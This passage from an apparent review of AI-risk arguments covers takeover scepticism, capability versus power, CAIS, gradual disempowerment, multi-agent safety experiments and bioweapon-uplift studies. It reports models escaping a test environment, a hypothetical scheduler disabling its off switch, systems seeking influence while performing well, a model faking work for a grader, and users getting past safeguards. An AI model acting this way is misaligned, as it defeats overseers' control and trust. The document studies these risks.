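The system also couldn't practise on real governments before attempting a takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars also improved by trying, collecting data and trying again, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road have serious consequences. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan says that systems can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have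 to do so inside real organisations. A takeover would be an extreme example because the system would have to handle surprises without that practice. Even with a 90% chance of coping with each surprise, it would have only a 12% chance of coping with twenty in a row.

Cotra asks in reply whether models might learn in domains where data is plentiful and transfer the skill to domains where it is scarce. The evidence since then partly favours Cotra. In 2025, *AGI is not a milestone*, a post by Narayanan and Kapoor, described learning on the fly as an open research problem, but GPT-6 Astra has since worked out unfamiliar games within a session. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe similar progress at the strategy video game Slay the Spire, which the best models had trouble beating in the spring but won in more than nine runs out of ten on its basic setting by October. However,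 the rules of these games stay fixed while the model learns them, whereas a government that has discovered an attack can change the rules in response to what it has learned about the attacker.

### Power as something people grant

Arguments about AI risk often begin with the claim that humans dominate other species because we are more intelligent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, attributes most of this dominance to shared knowledge and institutions. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because the American inherits generations of discoveries and lives among institutions that help strangers cooperate. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. An AI somewhat cleverer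 than one person would have no obvious way to outdo a whole society at making weapons.

Carlsmith makes a related concession about his backdrop picture, in which intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force and building agents much more intelligent than humans is therefore "playing with fire". Human dominance is the usual evidence for this, but he points out that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent. In a footnote he adds that the picture may require "fuller automation of human cognitive abilities" than his advanced-capability condition implies. A system could meet that condition through engineering alone, without the communication and cooperation that helped to make humans powerful, and human history would then be poor evidence of what it could do. Anyone who believed that APS systems could disempower humanity because humans came to dominate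 other animals therefore needs another reason, though this does not refute Carlsmith's more specific argument about those systems.

AI can read much of what people have written, and Grace guesses that it would be better than humans at absorbing information and at coordinating. But it might lack a place in society. If a system has no legal rights and its owner keeps the money it earns, its work may enrich everyone else without giving it any more influence.

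Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* distinguishes capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to modify the environment. Unlike capability, which is a property of the system, power depends on what people let the system do. They expect companies to withhold power from systems that have not proved reliable, since unreliable systems are bad for business. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

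This describes ordinary commerce well, but capability and power are harder to separate than they seem. A model that can hack can get access that nobody granted, as OpenAI's models did when they left their test environment and breached Hugging Face. Good behaviour in easy settings can also mislead. Claude Mythos 5 judged attacks soundly when questioned but often carried them out during a long task. A system like Mythos 5 might therefore pass the early tests that the paperclip robot would fail.

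Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and different pressures. This is a large exception, because armed forces have strong reasons to give a system power before it has proved reliable, especially if they think a rival is about to do the same.

### Filling a gap or going round it

A system does not need to have an ability itself to make use of it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AGI is not a milestone* that large language models are at best mediocre at chess, but a model that can use the internet can download a chess engine and beat any human. Testing the model alone would not reveal this. A system could also pay people to do work it does badly, or pass the work to another AI system.

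Sceptics can answer that people have the same tools. Grace notes that an AI artist would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use AI to make pictures. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. This is persuasive for large decisions that people make slowly. Someone buying a house, for example, loses little by having to fetch a calculator. But Grace thinks an independent system might keep a substantial advantage in some tasks, including those that require responding to a rapidly changing strategic situation. A takeover attempt could easily be one of these.

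Sceptics can also object that asking for help could expose the AI's plan. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 60% is only the chance that a helper does the work well, and approaching helpers carries a separate 30% chance of exposing the plan. The overall chance of success then falls from 44% to about 31%. Grace adds that people have reason to avoid dealing with AI systems whose values they cannot check, even competent ones.

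How much this matters depends on which ability the system lacks. A company that rents out servers doesn't need to know what they are for, so a system can buy computing power without revealing much. Judgement about an unexpected setback is much harder to buy, because the adviser has to understand the situation and therefore much of the plan. Delegation fills gaps in breadth more easily than gaps in learning ability, and the second step of the sceptical argument relies on both kinds of gap.

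Great strength in one area could make a weakness in another irrelevant. A system that can hide copies of itself has less need to talk its operators out of switching it off, and Karnofsky argues that sheer numbers make up for a lack of superhuman ability. Similarly, Transformer writes that "a toddler with a gun can still be deadly." This image fits misuse better than takeover, because one overwhelming ability may be enough to do enormous harm, but keeping power means dealing with new kinds of resistance for years. Transformer divides the risks in the same way.

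There may also be no room for overwhelming strength, which Grace calls "headroom", in the areas that matter. Nobody can play noughts and crosses much better than a competent adult, and weather forecasts may never reach much further ahead than they do now, because the weather is chaotic. In a contest there is usually room to beat a human opponent, but the advantage may vanish once both sides have AI, as when automated prosecutors face automated defence lawyers. Grace also observes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence reliably brings power. But that evidence covers a narrow range of ability, and she guesses that there is a lot of headroom.

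Narayanan and Kapoor made this kind of doubt testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They had already dismissed tests in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. In the later experiment, AI raised more money than professional canvassers, but only £1 was at stake, so the result doesn't refute their prediction about persuasion. The related experiments on opinions do count against their broader view that human limits on speed are irrelevant in most areas, because the AI's lead seemed to come mostly from its speed.

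### Failing a definition and lacking an ability

The argument works only if "AGI" means the same thing in its third and fourth steps. In the third it means whatever a takeover requires, but in the fourth it usually means something more demanding, such as matching people at nearly every task or having a single, unlimited faculty of intelligence. A system might fall well short of the second meaning and still have what a takeover requires.

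Sceptics also cannot argue both that AGI is an incoherent concept and that takeover requires it. If "AGI" has no coherent meaning, neither does "takeover requires AGI", so that claim cannot show that takeover is impossible. Someone who agrees with Mueller about the concept still has to examine the abilities one at a time.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that a system's odd failures reveal less about its general intelligence than they seem to. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Goals and environments are countless, and there is no objective way to weight them, so no single scale can rank every system. They call human abilities "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman skill with mistakes that few people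 would make. An image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, which would show that it was far below us if intelligence were one quantity. But people also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that we lack general intelligence.

On this account, a model that fails at some simple task might still have everything a takeover requires, provided the takeover doesn't involve that task. Human conquerors also had plenty of gaps in their abilities, and many could not read.

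Sceptics can also use the same theory. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn just as firmly against inferring broad ability from excellent performance on one kind of task, so mastery of unfamiliar games is weak evidence that a model could outmanoeuvre a government. They also expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at things that seem obvious. Researchers can already make changes to an image that people don't notice but that reliably mislead a classifier. An opponent who found a similar weakness in a hostile system could exploit it repeatedly, and a single strange mistake could ruin a plan that allows only one attempt at each step. But such a weakness would be hard to find in time, because people tend to look for mistakes that a person would make.

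Sceptics could avoid the trouble over definitions by dropping the term "AGI". Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, recommends naming the specific milestone that someone expects to change things, such as "AI that is as adaptable as humans". Sceptics would then argue that takeover requires human-level adaptability under opposition, and that AI is not close to it. This version is coherent, and it does not depend on whether a system can draw, do accounts or pass for a person. It also does not use the vagueness of "AGI" as a reason to think AI is safe. It is a claim about current and future systems that evidence could overturn.

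### How fast the gaps are closing

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how long "a very long way off" might be. It tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects from start to finish. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, the 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each result with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

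*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better models were only part of the cause. 新智元 reports that the July agents worked with a second agent, which inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. These differences make the scores harder to compare, but the use of a second agent supports the reply that other systems can fill gaps, because an agent that was poor at checking its own work did better once another agent checked it.

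The rise also shows how quickly the success rate can increase as an agent's gaps close. Suppose that every project has ten independent requirements and a client rejects any result that misses one. An agent that meets each requirement 69% of the time will satisfy the client on about 2.5% of projects. At 91.5%, it will succeed on about 41%. Moderate improvements in many abilities can therefore turn almost certain failure into frequent success, so a success rate near zero is poor evidence that success is decades away. Further gains may be harder, since succeeding on 90% of projects would require the agent to meet each requirement 99% of the time.

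Epoch AI found the same pattern in its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average, but even the newer models that Hong tested in November did not meet Epoch's standard for employees. Partial success is of little use to an employer who needs the whole job done, and would be even less useful to a system with only one chance to take power.

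Checking work is one of the abilities where AI systems still lag. 新智元 reports that automated judges overestimated GPT-5.5's score on the index nearly threefold. In one project the model had submitted a fake picture of a 3D design, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the design. A system that cannot tell good work from bad will also have trouble knowing whether its plan is succeeding, at least until someone reacts.

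In each of these projects, the client writes a brief and no opponent changes the task to make the agent fail. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks on a computer and leaves out dealing with other people. The fast progress undermines the claim that broadly capable AI is remote, but it hardly affects the claim that AI cannot yet adapt to determined human opponents, because these tests do not measure that ability.

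## Loss of control through many specialised systems

A collection of specialised AI systems could have a broad range of abilities even if no single system did, just as a hospital can treat almost any illness although no single doctor there can. The sceptical argument about gaps assumes instead that one system must have every ability a takeover requires. If the collection had no aims of its own, much of the takeover argument would not apply to it, but people might still lose control to it without any system trying to take control.

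### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler (2019) gives the fullest account of such a collection in *Reframing Superintelligence* and calls it Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, describes a service as delivering bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. Translating well may require wide knowledge of the world, but the task ends once the text is translated.

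The collection becomes general because one of its services builds new ones when people want something that no existing service can do. Drexler argues that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence, which can belong to different systems. The collection as a whole has breadth and learning ability, although a typical service in it may have neither. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that automated development could produce an intelligence explosion before anyone built a single general agent. This picture still includes agents, as products that people order for particular jobs.

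CAIS is meant to weaken three premises of the takeover argument. Premise 1 becomes doubtful because people who can get any service they want have less reason to build a general agent. Premise 2 loses support because a service with a bounded goal gains little from surviving or from extra resources, and a collection of goal-directed parts need not pursue any goal as a whole. Premise 4 becomes weaker because services can check one another, and Drexler considers collusion between them fragile and easy to disrupt. He still warns that services could empower bad actors, get their users addicted or help someone build a dangerous agent.

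Language models have since become far broader than the services of 2019. Drexler takes this into account in "Orchestrating Intelligence", a June 2025 essay in the newsletter *AI Prospects*, writing that in the emerging AI ecosystem "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". A broad model would then be one component among many, perhaps the one that interprets requests and passes them on. In another post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler writes that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

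### Whether services would stay separate

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only inform people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act for themselves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that companies are making their models more agentic because customers want it. Companies now sell their leading models as agents, which largely supports these claims. But an agent can work on a project for a week, deliver a bounded result and stop, so the demand for agents is weaker evidence that customers want agents with open-ended goals.

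A planning service might also recommend that its controller use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical tool that has to find the best plan using whatever resources its controller has. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent. The controller could refuse, but would then have to accept a worse plan.

The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah have also suggested that services could plan as one system once people combine them. Carlsmith's definition of an APS system already allows for this. The extended dispatcher, the imagined delivery scheduler that could disable its own off switch, shows how it might happen. Disabling the switch paid off only over plans of 11 days or more, so a version limited to ten days would not disable it. Suppose that this version offers several ten-day plans instead of only its best,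 and that a second service chooses the sequence of three plans with the most deliveries over 30 days. The winning sequence begins by disabling the switch, which raises expected deliveries from about 22 days' worth to 28. The second service needs no information about the switch, because it only compares totals. Limiting each service is therefore not enough if people select the combined result for its long-term performance.

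### Failures without a power-seeking agent

Humans could lose control of the future to AI services even if those services never combine into an agent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes two ways this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A system can learn by trial and error to persuade people or to reduce reported crime, so these tasks are easier than helping people find out what is true or preventing crime. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints might eventually do so by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining.

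People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to work for a while, until the systems become so complex that people need AI to correct them, and have to judge that AI by simple measures too. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. This scenario does not depend on premise 2, and each system could be narrow. But it does require similar systems in most of the institutions that might correct one another, because if only the police had the problem, courts and newspapers could expose it.

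Christiano's second story brings back power-seeking, and the concern is the same whether the reasoning takes place in one computer or across a whole economy. Training and competition favour systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence has a reason to perform well until it can keep its influence without doing so. A war or a serious cyberattack might set off so many automation failures at once that people could not recover. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training will produce systems that seek influence, so this version of premise 2 is still a conjecture.

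Andrew Critch's argument relies even less on any particular agent. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he describes "robust agent-agnostic processes", which tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, it makes little difference who leads, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

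Critch's main example develops the economy of autonomous corporations that he and Krueger had described, adding that the corporations use up resources people need to live. AI replaces managers before engineers in one version and after them in another. Competition to produce more drives both versions, so repairing or closing one company would not stop the process. However, a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and compete just as well, and its profits would go to people. Competition explains the automation, but the harm also requires that the companies' aims drift from their owners' interests and that the owners cannot correct them. Critch's story includes both, because the companies' real objectives come from training and are opaque.

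Critch's "flash war" scenario requires much less capable AI than the network of companies, which needs systems that can cover mining, construction, energy, software and finance between them. Two countries each use AI to detect attacks, and each has promised to answer an attack with annihilation. One detector malfunctions and sets off a war, whether a machine retaliates automatically or an officer follows instructions to trust the detector. The detector is narrow, cannot learn and has no aims.

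### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most developed argument for passive loss of control. It has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, though not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without human work and thought.
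3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes the others worse. Rich companies can buy political influence, for example.
6. People eventually become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

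Much of the argument depends on the second step. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for people. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. This evidence is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them.

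The third step again requires breadth. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. People become dispensable only if AI can also do the jobs they would move to, including the physical work of soldiers and police. No single system has to do all of this, but together the systems must cover most of the work of the economy and the state, and be able to learn new jobs as they appear. Drexler's service for developing services would provide that ability to learn. A world of bounded services could therefore avoid the conditions for takeover and still meet the main condition for disempowerment.

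Specialised systems probably have to cover nearly all human tasks before humanity loses control. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. This makes sense if machines can't finish a product without human help, because the last human tasks are then scarce and valuable. But those tasks may employ few people. If a country has 100 million workers and only one million remain essential, the government has to keep that one million on its side and can neglect the rest. Most people could therefore lose their influence long before humanity as a whole does.

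Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people live comfortably on investments or state payments while AI systems make most of the decisions. In the absolute form, AI-run activities outbid people for land and energy, and basic goods become unaffordable. Automation alone would not turn the relative form into the absolute one, because people who owned the AI companies could still spend the profits on human needs. The shift would also require that ownership stop giving people control, or that a few owners not care about everyone else.

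### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2035, convincing fakes, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unstable financial products have already damaged trust and institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Each of these harms could come from a different system, and none requires AI to replace human labour.

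The accumulative argument depends on how well society repairs itself. Suppose that AI does five points of damage to institutions each year, and that society repairs a fixed share of all outstanding damage at the end of each year. If the share is half, the damage never exceeds 10 points. If it is 5%, the damage climbs towards 100. Steady harm therefore leads to collapse only if it also weakens society's ability to repair the damage, for instance by destroying trust in the courts and news organisations that would expose it.

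In 2022, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen made the more modest claim that current and near-term AI can act as a risk factor, meaning that it makes some other catastrophe more likely. As an invented example, if AI-generated misinformation raised the annual chance of nuclear war from 1% to 1.5%, the chance over 50 years would rise from 39% to 53%. This argument assumes less capable AI than any of the others, but the catastrophe might happen without people ever losing control of an AI system.

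### Whether people would stop it

One objection to all the slow versions is that people can vote, regulate, strike or stop delegating. Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to those that don't. Each side may be right about different decisions. A company choosing where to build a factory can easily spend a week reviewing an AI's proposal, but a company that changes its prices every second can't review each change. People could also lose control while keeping the final say, if they approved proposals they no longer understood.

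Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for including feedback that worsens the risks but leaving out feedback that would reduce them. People have often resisted disruptive technology, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and when US screenwriters won rules on the use of AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than the machine-breakers did. Differences between countries also make a uniform worldwide decline less likely. For example, the European Union's labour protections might soften the shock. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, so these cases are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed.

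Kulveit and colleagues reply that the process weakens people's ability to resist it. Companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying. If a government taxes AI companies and supports its citizens with the money, the citizens depend on the government more than it depends on them. AI could also help police predict and prevent protests. In one version of Critch's scenario, countries that regulate strictly have to relax their rules or fall behind, and no government can shut the companies down without fighting the people who depend on them.

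The outcome may depend on timing. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so people have the most power early on. In the simplified model, that is also when wages are rising and people have the least to protest about. Democratic resistance is therefore a good answer to the argument only if people act on early warnings, before they are worse off. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, while people still have power, though the upheaval might be violent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

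Preventing this loss of control would also require looking beyond individual systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent. It describes much of the work of managing it as coming after deployment, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs.

### How groups of agents behave

Experiments can test whether AI systems that behave well individually also behave well as a group, though they can't yet test the disempowerment of a society. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single Claude agents and to teams of a project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more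 than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of 100 test patients, but 28 of the 100 had sepsis. The agents therefore had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

Teams caught fewer cases than single agents did, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, but by only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's behaviour on its own, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

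Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after controlling for those three behaviours. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

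Neither a group chat nor peer review reliably helped, even when reviewers looked specifically for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. All the agents were Claude models and the goals conflicted by design, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other teams. The failure is still awkward for CAIS, because agents that kept to their assigned tasks were doing what a bounded service should do, and no agent had been assigned the safety of the whole program.

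The programmers shared a goal, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that served different people and drew on the same limited resource. They tested 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

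| Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per person, with messages | One agent per person, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Larger groups did worse. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In another setting, agents placed group orders for food or travel. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the key request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not reached its working context when it did so.

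Different remedies worked in different settings. A lead agent helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead check out made almost no difference to the group orders. When a rule blocked checkout on those orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 46% when they were simply rerun. At a simulated clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

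These failures make a takeover by a collection of systems look harder, since agents that can't share a budget would struggle to coordinate against humanity. This difficulty may not last, because fairly simple changes removed much of the problem, and copies of one model with the same aim might cooperate better than agents with rival users. The failures also make passive loss of control look easier, because harm can arise when every agent is doing its own job and none is seeking power.

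The remedies also conflict with Drexler's design. A lead agent that understands the whole system and can overrule its parts restores responsibility, but it concentrates knowledge and authority, which bounded services were supposed to avoid. A person could take that role instead, as long as the system stayed slow and simple enough for them to follow.

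## Misuse arguments based on help in a single domain

In takeover and in passive loss of control, people can no longer direct the AI systems around them. In deliberate misuse, a person directs a system perfectly well and uses it to cause harm. The argument that AI makes this more dangerous has four premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Many of them fail, or never try, because they lack the skill.
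3. AI will supply that skill.
4. Defences will not improve fast enough to make up for it.

If all four premises are true, successful attacks will become more common. The argument doesn't depend on AGI, because the system needs to be good only at whatever the attack involves. It also avoids the most disputed part of the takeover argument, because people supply the motive. It doesn't require a fault that developers fail to correct, since a system can work exactly as they intended and still help an attacker.

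Katja Grace and two co-authors describe a wider family of arguments in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*. In these arguments, AI speeds up the development of dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them. There are four versions:

- **Faster discovery.** New weapons arrive sooner, so people have less time to prepare for them.
- **A vulnerable world.** A new technology lets small groups do enormous damage without giving anyone else a comparable defence.
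- **Unpopular projects.** Large destructive projects used to need many workers, and most people would refuse to take part. AI could do the work instead.
- **Accidents.** Powerful technologies become more common, and some of them go wrong although nobody meant any harm.

These versions require different amounts of breadth. An AI that replaces a team of unwilling colleagues has to do many people's jobs, and one that discovers new weapons has to do research. An AI that explains a known method to one person can be much narrower. The four premises at the start of this section and most of the evidence concern this last case.

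### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and older models. For example, a chatbot that repeats a dangerous fact from an encyclopaedia adds hardly any risk.

The result depends on what counts as already available. OpenAI and Anthropic both compare their models with older tools. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used tools from 2023 as the baseline. Comparing a model with rivals' latest models would be misleading. If five companies released equally helpful models in the same month, each could truthfully claim that its model added nothing beyond the other four, even though the five together had added a great deal.

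Uplift is only part of the calculation, because the number of people who try also matters:

Expected successes = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds

Suppose that without AI there would be 40 attempts at some kind of attack in a decade, each with a 0.5% chance of success. The numbers are invented.

| Case | Attempts | Chance of success for each | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
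|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 0.5% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Fivefold uplift | 40 | 2.5% | 1 | 64% |
| Fivefold uplift, twice as many attempts | 80 | 2.5% | 2 | 87% |

The number of attempts could rise because people who once thought an attack was hopeless decide to try. Uplift studies can't measure this, since the researchers recruit the participants and set the task. Defenders would have to stop nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded to bring the last row back to 0.2 expected successes.

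### Novices and experts

An average chance of success can hide large differences between attackers. Suppose novices make 38 of the original 40 attempts, with a 0.01% chance each, and experts make the other two, with a chance of just under 10% each. The expected number of successes is still 0.2, but nearly all of it comes from the experts. Multiplying the novices' chances by five would add only about 0.015 to that number, whereas raising the experts' chances by half would add about 0.1. Modest help for experts could therefore matter straight away, while help for novices matters if it is enormous or draws in many more people.

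Novices need a broader AI than experts do. A specialised biology model, trained on DNA or protein sequences, might predict how changing a protein will affect its function. That might be all the help an expert needs, but it is of little use to a novice, who wouldn't know what to ask or what to do with the answer. A novice needs an AI that can plan the work, explain each step and find out what went wrong, and general chatbots are much better suited to that.

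General models are also becoming good at specialized work. In a test that Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading human experts at designing biological sequences.

The few public cases involve experts. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases, all involving scientists. Research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose, so these cases are weak evidence about intent. But they suggest that a company watching only for beginners will miss the people most likely to succeed.

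### What the controlled studies found

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026) points out that it was still unclear whether such a model could help novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. In February 2026, two studies of novices, one conducted at computers and the other in a laboratory, reported very different results.

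The computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), had 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had access to several leading models of mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. That comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

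The models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them, so the participants were not using the models' full capabilities. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading models with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

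This null result does not rule out a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through each task before they stopped.

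Small gains can compound over a long process. If five independent steps each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole process would become 5.4 times as likely to succeed. The trial found no sign of such compounding. For the three core tasks together, the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes the roughly fivefold uplift in this hypothetical example. But that evidence applies to complete novices using mid-2025 models.

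Studies of experts have been smaller and have tested written plans instead of laboratory work. In one of Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors that would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Protocols from the Mythos Preview group were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. Every participant's protocol contained at least one of these errors. In five runs without a human partner, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists may have added very little.

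Later models save experts a lot of time but still have poor judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November report on exercises that gave expert teams 16 hours to complete a research task with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, but no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model exaggerated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

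Most of these expert exercises are too small to support firm conclusions. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic's judgement about new weapons may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons.

### Why companies added safeguards anyway

Developers have added safeguards without waiting for proof of uplift. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It described these as a precaution, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give such help to people with basic scientific training. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason.

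By June 2026 Anthropic was more worried about its models helping experts. It concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, but found this judgement "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. It expected Mythos 5 to speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances, and thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It therefore restricted advanced biology in the public version.

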